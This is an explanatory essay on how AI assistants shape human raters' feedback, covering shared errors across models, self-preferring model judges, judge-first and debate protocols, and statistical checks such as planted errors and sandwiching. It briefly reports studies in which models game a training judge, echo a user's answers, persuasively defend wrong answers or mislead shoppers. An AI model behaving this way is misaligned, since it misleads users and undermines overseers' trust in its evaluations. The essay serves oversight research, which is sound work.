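Several causes are likely. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a common misconception can enter all their models. Some models also learn from another model's outputs, which can copy its mistakes along with its knowledge. Similar training methods may contribute too, since Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In their preliminary analysis, difficult questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

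Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. But a model's name doesn't reliably indicate its origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link. Mistakes in answer keys may also account for some of the similarity, because capable models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

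### Judges that prefer familiar output

A model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues showed that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An old assistant used as a judge could hold back a better successor by underrating it.

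Excluding the judge's own model family does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The similar models were often more accurate, which explained part of the link, but it remained after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge). One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

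Judges can also favor their own writing when no factual error is involved. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. According to the blog post *ai ai*, training a model to be better or worse at this recognition also changed the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may instead treat a certain style as good, and so both write in that style and reward it. If so, an assistant from another company that has learned to favor the same style will have the same bias.

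A preference for AI writing in general would have a similar effect. The newsletter *AI Research Briefs* reports that in a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones 87–88% of the time, and AI-written abstracts of scientific papers 77% of the time. Dataconomy reported that human evaluators had a much weaker and less consistent preference for the AI texts, so better writing doesn't seem to be the whole reason.

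Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models in 2026 and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

An earlier round of the same project shows the kind of difference a judge would need to notice. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe asking Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for a graphic and giving it many examples of Epoch's style. The model crammed in too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart. An assistant that preferred the crowded version would push raters toward a successor with the same fault, and a hurried rater might well take its advice.

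### What a second model can still add

A second model can still help. In the essay example, it corrected 8 of the first model's 20 errors even with a φ of 0.5, and the two models that Shi and colleagues tested could also have corrected many of each other's mistakes.

Choosing an assistant from a different maker may still do little to reduce shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true, and counted how often the probes for both models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type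 of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This follows from the formula for φ, in which the rate of shared errors depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how strongly their errors correlate. A modest drop in correlation lowers that rate by only about one percentage point. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer could therefore gain much more by testing candidate pairs than by picking an assistant from a rival company.

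The best evidence for diversity in training comes from a different experiment by Goel and colleagues, which trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller supervisors already specialized in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%, so the students had combined knowledge from both models instead of copying the supervisor.

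The students improved more when their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The gap in accuracy between the two models accounted for much of this pattern, but not all of it. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, because nobody yet has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

An assistant's specialization may matter more than its origin. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, yet caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. For the essay raters, a critic trained only to look for unanswered objections might be more useful than another general assistant, even if it came from the same developer.

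The two models may also become less independent with use. If one company's raters work with another company's assistant, their ratings can pass that assistant's blind spots on to the first company's next model. That model and the assistant will then share errors that the two companies' models didn't share before, and the assistant will be a weaker check in the next round.

### Measuring what a second model adds

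A developer can start with planted errors, such as the essays with a deleted counterargument. Each model judges every item without seeing the other's answer. The developer counts how many of the first model's errors the second exposes, and how often the second objects to something the first got right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach, looking only at questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, because questions both answer correctly don't show whether one would expose the other's mistakes.

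These counts should be separate for each kind of error. If the first assistant misses 100 deleted counterarguments, a second general model might find 6 of them and a specialized critic 50. The overall φ could still be almost the same for both if counterarguments are a small part of the test. A second run of the original assistant is a useful baseline, because a model's answers vary between runs and this variation may explain some of the apparent diversity.

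The test also needs enough errors. If a second model exposes 8 of 20 errors, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 19% to 64%, which is too wide to choose between candidates. With 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33–47%.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for an answer key when none exists. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were.

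The method can't detect an error that both assistants make consistently. An assistant that never thinks of missing counterarguments will accept the claim that the bus essay answers its critics and reject the claim that it leaves them unanswered. A second assistant with the same blind spot will give the same answers, and their agreement will look exactly like two correct judgments.

Finally, a second model helps train a better successor only if raters act on its correct objections rather than siding with the original assistant. To test this, the developer would have to randomly assign raters to see either the original assistant's output or the output of both models, then compare their accuracy on the items that the original gets wrong.

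## How can raters be helped without being led?

Whichever model advises raters, the developer also decides when they see the advice, how much of it they see, and whether every rater sees it. These choices can help raters keep some of the judgment that an assistant would otherwise replace. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from medicine, quizzes and reading tests, not from people rating AI models.

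### Judging before seeing the suggestion

In the simplest protocol, the rater judges an item alone and the software stores the answer. The software then shows the suggestion, the rater keeps or changes the answer, and the software stores the final answer. Psychologists have long used this sequence to study advice. They call it a judge-advisor system, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes.

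Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from research on medical errors and adapted it to AI assistance. They treated it as one of several "cognitive forcing functions," steps that interrupt a quick decision and make people think it through. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

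When the AI was wrong, people working alone still found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately found it only 8% of the time. Those in the three forcing conditions found it 27% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%). The 27% combines all three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show how much judging first contributes by itself.

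In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied only when raters saw an AI tool's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

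Judging first made the radiologists less influenced by the AI's advice, both good and bad. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, their accuracy when judging first was higher when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and lower when the AI was right (94% against 96%). Nineteen people are too few to establish differences this small. The extra step didn't lengthen the average review, which took just over three minutes either way.

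On their second look, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI. A first answer can evidently become an anchor too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before seeing any AI output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer. Interface details may also matter. In the experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the first choice was already filled in when participants decided again, so keeping it took no effort.

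Physicians in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, changed their answers far more often. Those who judged first scored 75% on diagnostic cases before consulting a customized GPT-4 and 82% afterwards. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. The overall difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance, but physicians who consulted the AI from the start did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Comparing the stored first answers with the later ones shows that, after physicians saw the AI's advice, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

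The trial also showed a less obvious way this protocol can fail. Physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyze the case independently first. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen any answers. An assistant's agreement is weak evidence that the rater is right if it has seen the rater's answer, so the software has to hide the rater's and the assistant's judgments from each other.

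Raters may not welcome the extra step of judging first. The radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, and in the meal experiment, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A developer who chooses a rating tool by asking raters which one they prefer may therefore choose one that leads them.

Duolingo's labeling project *WhoSaidIt* uses the judge-first order but doesn't test its effect. A senior expert reviews selected disagreements between annotators and the model, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. But before people relabeled any texts, GPT-4o had helped the experts work out the labeling rules, and disagreements between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the old labels had largely determined which texts were chosen. An annotator who has seen no model suggestion may therefore still be applying a rule that a model helped write.

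### Which answer should train the model?

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of essay drafts in two stages, with the same invented accuracy rates as in the earlier example. The assistant favors the better draft in 80 pairs and the worse one in 20.

| | Pairs | Right at first | Right after the suggestion | Corrections gained | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 80 | 56 | 72 | 16 | 0 |
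| Assistant wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| All pairs | 100 | 68 | 80 | 16 | 4 |

A developer who stored only the final answers would see 80 right and 20 wrong. A developer who also stored the first answers would see that raters had originally got 4 of those 20 right.

As in the earlier example, training on the revised answers strengthens the reward on the 80 pairs where the assistant is right. If the 20 pairs where it is wrong share a feature, such as a missing counterargument, this training also reverses the reward on those pairs. Training on the first answers keeps the reward correct in direction for both groups, but makes it much weaker on the 80 pairs.

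Throwing out the 20 changed answers doesn't solve the problem. That would leave 8 right answers and 8 wrong ones among the pairs that the assistant got wrong, so the model would learn nothing about the missing counterarguments.

When the rater's first answer conflicts with the assistant's, it is better to have a third person settle the dispute without seeing either answer. There are 36 such conflicts here: 24 pairs that only the assistant got right and 12 that only the rater got right. If the third person settled them all correctly, 92 of the 100 labels would be right. The rater and the assistant both got the other 8 wrong from the start, so comparing their answers can't reveal those errors. Reviewing only the 20 changed answers would take less work but give only 84 correct labels.

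A developer who doesn't have the budget for a third judgment could use revised answers for the kinds of error the assistant is known to catch and first answers for the rest. This requires knowing roughly which kinds of error the assistant misses.

### Evidence without a verdict

Raters can also see the assistant's evidence without its conclusion. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations helped inexperienced raters without making them noticeably worse at judging the cases the AI got wrong, although the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice.

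But the assistant still chooses which evidence appears. The fact-checking interface guaranteed that quotations matched the web page, but carried a warning that they might be insufficient or irrelevant. In the bus example, an assistant could accurately quote passages about passenger numbers and traffic from both drafts but leave out lost fares. A rater could weigh those passages carefully and still miss the difference that matters. It might help to ask raters, before they see the evidence, to write down what they want to check, but this would add work and needs testing.

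Another option is to withhold the assistant's output only when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. The interface hid inaccurate predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. This reduced the overall harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was present. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, a danger that omissions also pose for essay raters. The researchers knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas a developer would have to rely on the model's confidence.

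### Arguments on both sides

In a debate about the bus essay, one AI system would argue for the smoother draft and another for the draft that deals with the cost. This could correct the imbalance that misled the rater, because a system defending the second draft is more likely to mention that draft's main strength.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results for human judges. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer, and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters did not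 improve accuracy.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. When language models acted as judges, this raised their accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser. If raters' approval shapes each new assistant, repeated training may make a lone assistant better at defending wrong answers, while an opponent gives the judge some protection.

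Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge can't easily find out. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges, debate without this information gap did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly (summarized in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues seemed to ignore the opposing arguments, perhaps because they could search the web themselves and neither argument answered the other. Still, the second argument seems to have prevented the over-reliance that a single argument with a verdict caused.

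Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life," a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that consulted a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

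The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because participants started below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs about the topics. If a debate only made people unsure, their accuracy would still rise toward 50%. The percentages imply about 92 participants, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 67%. Other participants, who later discussed their answers in groups, improved from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

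The discussion added nothing, and combining people's separate answers by vote worked better. Giving confident people's votes more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Developers who use debates should therefore collect each rater's verdict before the raters discuss it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also examined judges' earlier beliefs, using debates about COVID-19. People judged 70.1% of claims correctly with debate, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate mainly as a way to produce training rewards, not as help for human raters. Replacing the human judge with a model may save money and improve accuracy, but it removes the person who might notice what neither debater mentions.

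That is the main weakness of debate as protection against shared blind spots. Both debaters are often copies of one model. If the model never considers lost fares, the copy defending the better draft will defend it on other grounds. Khan and colleagues found that judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Debates also depend on evidence that judges can trust. Without verified quotations, a debater could have invented a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. An editing session contains text to quote, but quotations can't settle whether a question was worth the writer's time.

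### Warnings, training and selection

Warnings are easy to add but seem to have little effect. In the school-plan study by Akter and colleagues, a warning about anchoring barely reduced analysts' agreement with the model. Analysts also worked fastest after the warning, at 90 words per minute compared with 71 with suggestions alone. This doesn't suggest closer scrutiny, though they had also had the most practice by then.

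In an earlier stage of the study, two analysts who saw the model's topics and the warning produced a list of 11 topics, 7 of which matched the model's. Two who saw the topics without the warning had 3 matches out of 8, and two who worked unaided had 4 out of 15. Groups of two are too small to show that the warning backfired, but there is no sign that it worked. Repeated warnings did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking study either.

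A general warning doesn't help raters tell good suggestions from bad ones. A specific warning, such as "This assistant rarely notices missing counterarguments", would be more useful because raters would know where to look. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-AI teams do better when people learn their own and the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But a developer can only teach raters about weaknesses that someone has already found.

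Developers can also select raters. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. They didn't use the right answers to choose judges because developers often won't have them. This worked for debates, but agreement is a risky criterion when all raters use the same assistant, since it favors people who follow the assistant's suggestions. Training and selection are also expensive. The study took more than a thousand hours of paid judging, including weeks of practice and refinement before the main test.

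A developer could instead look for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait Buçinca and colleagues measured with a short questionnaire in the meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy in finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Only the high scorers clearly improved on the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement.

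Choosing skeptical raters is less certain to help because they reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones, as the emissions-data experiment showed. Selecting raters for either trait could also make them less like a model's eventual users. For example, people who enjoy hard problems might reward an editing assistant for asking more questions than most writers want to answer.

### Separate people with and without help

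The most thorough protection is to have some people rate with AI assistance and others without it. Software randomly assigns each rater to one group, sends both groups the same items, and either combines their answers by a fixed rule or passes disagreements to someone else. Jain and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which the AI and unassisted people judged separately. Their combined judgments beat the AI's alone, even after the raters had gained practice.

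Using separate assisted and unassisted groups keeps unassisted answers more independent than two-stage rating does. In two-stage rating, people answer each item before seeing the assistant's suggestion, but they gradually learn how the assistant judges, and this influences their later first answers. They can also put less effort into first answers because they expect the assistant to catch their mistakes. Raters who never see suggestions avoid both problems. But separate groups don't show which correct answers a particular person abandoned after seeing a suggestion.

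Having both assisted and unassisted raters judge every item roughly doubles the human work, though a developer can give the unassisted raters only a random sample. The two groups could also do different jobs. Unassisted raters could identify what is missing from a draft, because an assistant's failure to point out a problem does the most harm there, while assisted raters check specific claims.

| Protocol | What the rater sees | What stays independent | Evidence | Main cost |
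|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The item, then the suggestion | The first answer | Less reliance on bad advice, but also on good advice | An extra step, and a third judgment for disputes |
| Evidence only | Search results or quotations | The conclusion, but not the choice of evidence | Helped new raters but not practiced ones | Time to read and weigh the evidence |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers | The choice between them | Helped when judges lacked information; mixed otherwise | Long reading and a way to verify quotations |
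| Warning | The suggestion and a caution | Nothing by design | Little or no reduction in anchoring | Almost none |
| Training or selection | Whatever the tool displays | Depends on the rater | Some raters resist bad advice better | Recruitment, practice and less typical raters |
| Separate groups | One group sees help, the other doesn't | All of the unassisted group's answers | Combining separate human and AI answers beat the AI alone | Up to twice as many ratings |

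These protocols control what raters see during the task, but not what they have learned from using the assistant elsewhere. A habitual user may miss the same things the assistant misses, even when judging before seeing its output. The experiment with sad and happy faces showed that people's judgment can begin to shift in this way within a single session.

Showing evidence before answers may not prevent such habits. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practiced checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practiced with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 returned to judge new claims with evidence but no AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and may have done slightly worse. The AI's answers were always correct during practice, so the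 study couldn't show whether its mistakes would have carried over.

Raters who have never used an AI assistant are increasingly hard to find, and they may not resemble the people who will use the new assistant. It is more practical to record which assistants each rater uses and how often, and to fill the unassisted group with people who have had little contact with the predecessor of the assistant they are rating.

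## How can a developer tell whether assisted feedback has gone wrong?

A developer can find out how an assistant affects raters' judgments by having people judge some of the same items without it. The developer draws a random sample of items that assisted raters have judged and gives it to people who see neither the assistant's output nor the earlier verdicts. The sample has to be random because a set of disputed items would show only how assistance affects disputed items.

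Suppose, with invented numbers, that assisted raters approve 85% of 10,000 outputs from a new editing assistant. Unassisted people then judge a random 400 of them.

| | Unassisted rater approves | Unassisted rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted rater approves | 270 | 70 |
| Assisted rater rejects | 34 | 26 |

In this sample, assisted raters approved 340 outputs (85%) and unassisted raters approved 304 (76%), so unassisted approval was 9 points lower.

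### Correcting the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many cheap labels that may be biased with a few trusted ones. Their cheap labels are a machine-learning system's predictions, but the method assumes nothing about how the system works, so assisted judgments can take the same role. It takes the average of all the cheap labels and adds the average difference found in the sample:

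$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(u_j - a_j)$$

Here *a* is an assisted judgment and *u* an unassisted one, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The corrected approval rate is 0.85 − 0.09 = 0.76, or 76%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{u-a}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.50^2}{400} + \frac{0.36^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 71% to 81%. The 0.50 is the standard deviation of the differences. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no labels, the square of this standard deviation is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average difference. Here that is 0.26 − 0.09², or about 0.25.

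The correction adds no precision in this example. The 400 unassisted judgments alone give 76%, with a standard error of only 2.1 points. Assisted and unassisted raters disagreed on 104 of the 400 outputs, so the assisted labels poorly predict what unassisted people would have decided. If unassisted raters had rejected 36 of the outputs that assisted raters approved and agreed on everything else, the corrected estimate would have had a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the assisted labels would have been worth using.

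Newer versions of the method adjust how much weight the less trusted labels get. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even these versions can do worse than the trusted labels alone if the two kinds of label are too weakly correlated. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of trusted labels. That is 0.05 with 400 trusted labels and 0.19 with 30. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests a stricter rule for model judges, that the squared correlation should be at least 0.4 and that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. In the example, the squared correlation is about 0.04.

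The sample is still useful for detection. A gap of 9 points with a standard error of 2.5 is strong evidence that assistance changed how often raters approve.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often check that a model judge agrees with people and then rely on its scores. Arawjo uses a constructed example to show how this can go wrong. A student wants to know whether new style instructions improve an AI's written feedback. A model judge scores the feedback on 60 practice interviews, giving each a mark out of 25, and the average barely differs between the old and new instructions. The student scores 15 outputs from each version by hand, and the agreement with the judge looks excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the judge gives longer answers higher scores, and the new instructions make answers shorter. Using the hand scores to correct the judge's scores puts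 the new version ahead by 1.43 points, close to the 1.5-point difference built into the data.

The same thing could happen with assisted raters. If the assistant finds more clumsy sentences in drafts from models that ask awkward questions, assisted and unassisted raters could agree on most items and still disagree about which model is better. Arawjo recommends applying the correction even when agreement looks good, using at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each version, and never tuning the judge on those labels.

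Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that sending human raters the items on which an automatic score is least certain sometimes reduced error, but could increase it when people's judgments varied on items with confident scores. A shared blind spot may be such a case, because an assistant that never considers counterarguments can be confident that an essay needs none.

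Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method, in which the developer sorts items into groups by automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels, weighting each group by its size. With ten groups, correcting the result with the automatic scores reduced squared error by only another 1–5%. A method that used early labels to decide where to collect more was often more accurate, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

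### What a random sample can miss

Suppose 2% of the 10,000 outputs lack an important counterargument, and assisted raters approve all of these, whereas unassisted raters would reject 60%. This difference changes the overall approval rate by 1.2 points, less than half the standard error. The sample of 400 contains only about eight such outputs, and if unassisted raters reject five of the eight, the 95% interval for their true rejection rate runs from about 24% to 91%. A random sample would need 5,000 outputs to include about 100 of them. A developer could instead sample more of a particular kind of output, such as persuasive essays, but would need to suspect beforehand that the problem affects it.

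The correction also applies only to an average. It doesn't identify which of the 8,500 approvals were mistakes, so a reward model trained on them would still learn the bias.

The method corrects toward unassisted judgment, which may be further from the truth than assisted judgment. In the example, the assistant may have persuaded raters to approve 70 bad outputs, or it may have helped them see that 70 outputs were better than they looked. Experts could settle the 104 disagreements without knowing which group gave which verdict. They should also check some of the 296 agreements, since both raters may have made the same error. A second group of unassisted raters would show how much people disagree without an assistant.

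### Planting errors

A developer can create 200 test essays by deleting counterarguments from balanced ones, rather than waiting for examples to turn up. Assisted raters judge 100 of them and unassisted raters judge the other 100. If unassisted raters notice the missing counterarguments in 60 essays and assisted raters in 40, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34.

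Researchers can also plant errors in the assistant's advice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with access to an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. The experts rated how much they agreed with each AI score. A randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

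This is encouraging, but it comes from only 26 planted errors, all large and verifiable from the video. Experts can also doubt a score and still be swayed by it, as in the insider-trading example, so Dong and colleagues also define a measure of whether experts moved their own scores toward the planted error.

Their study also had an answer key that a researcher finalized after reading the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against this key and 0.85 against a consensus of the experts' unassisted scores. Part of that gap may come from the same inflation that assisted answer keys caused in the annotation studies, but the researcher may also have corrected some of the experts' mistakes.

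Planted errors have to be real errors. Reviewers checked this for *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments. They compared the original design with the altered one and chose the sounder of the two. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential.

Even valid planted errors tend to be easier to catch than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI reviewer of scientific papers it tested did worse on real mistakes than on inserted contradictions. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of these contradictions disrupted the flow of the text, which may have given them away. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a score meant to hold back wrong answers to database questions. For errors that only a model judge could catch, it held back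 70–90% of the planted ones, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore only weak evidence that natural errors are being caught, though a low rate is a clear warning that they are being missed.

### Answer keys that raters and assistants never see

Experts can supply an answer key that covers natural errors too. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a test called sandwiching from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without help from experts or their writings. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

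The non-experts are in the same position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that here experts can check the result. To test an assistant for raters, a developer would have to hide the experts' answers from the raters, the assistant and the people who tune it.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. People worked alone or with a chatbot to answer specialized exam questions, or questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult.

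| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The teams did about 10 points better than the model's best result. But each task had only four participants, after the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well alone. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, which raters usually can't do. They were also sometimes badly overconfident. When their combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

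Less encouragingly, Recchia and colleagues found in the same data that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Some of the teams' success may have come from people simply answering what they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy fails when the model is wrong about something they don't know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own studies, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. Showing participants arguments for both answers did not help overall, though it did improve accuracy where the model was wrong. In another study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Raters' confidence is therefore a poor sign that assisted feedback is sound.

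*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a task closer to teamwork. A non-expert can't fully specify the software they want, so they work with a model to write its requirements. The test is how close the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

### Judges that took no part in training

Experts can't read every conversation, so developers also test with model judges. These should differ from the judges that supplied rewards during training, as in Suh and colleagues' main test. If the training judge's scores rise and the new judge's don't, the model has probably learned to raise the training judge's scores without getting better. If both rise, the model may have improved, or the judges may share a bias.

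Even new judges can't replace people. In the same study, the judges slightly preferred an assistant that people found no better than the untrained one, although the two groups saw different tasks.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A person's opinion of a conversation can change once they see its results. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues propose training on feedback that evaluators give after seeing the real or simulated outcome. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate feedback and one on this hindsight feedback, with a language model as the evaluator for both.

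They then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and couldn't see the products' features without asking. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

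| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either. The problem appeared in the second rating, which was about one point lower. A developer of an editing assistant could look for a similar drop by asking writers to rate a session again after a skeptical reader has commented on the essay.

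Rating in hindsight catches an error only if the outcome reveals it. In the shopping study, the outcome revealed the fact that mattered. But if nobody who reads the bus essay asks about lost fares, the writer's second rating will be as high as the first. Simulated outcomes carry a further risk, because a simulated reader with the same blind spot as the editing assistant won't ask about fares either. Liang and colleagues argue that inaccuracies in a simulation do limited harm because the chatbot can't influence them through what it tells the user, but a shared blind spot doesn't depend on that influence.

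### Does the team beat both of its members?

For a collaborative model, the most important test is whether people and the model together do better than either would alone. If *T* is the team's accuracy, *H* the person's and *M* the model's, the gain from teamwork is

$$G = T - \max(H, M)$$

The developer should compare the team's results with the best the model can do alone. On the exam questions in the study by Bowman and colleagues, the team's gain was 9.8 points over the model's best method but would have been 18.2 over the simple prompt. In teamwork tasks, the person often also has information the model lacks, such as a budget or a deadline. The developer should give the model this information in writing when it works alone. Otherwise, the team may do better only because the person had that information.

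A developer can randomly assign people to work alone, with the old model, or with the new one on tasks whose results can be checked, such as planning a trip within fixed limits or finding errors in a budget. These people should be new to the model and its predecessors, since experienced users may have adapted to its gaps, and they should not have rated its training data.

A team's score can improve even if its teamwork doesn't. Suppose people score 60% alone and the old model scores 65% alone, but together they score 75%, which is 10 points more than the model alone. The new model scores 80%, both alone and with people. The team's score has risen by 5 points, but the people no longer add anything to it.

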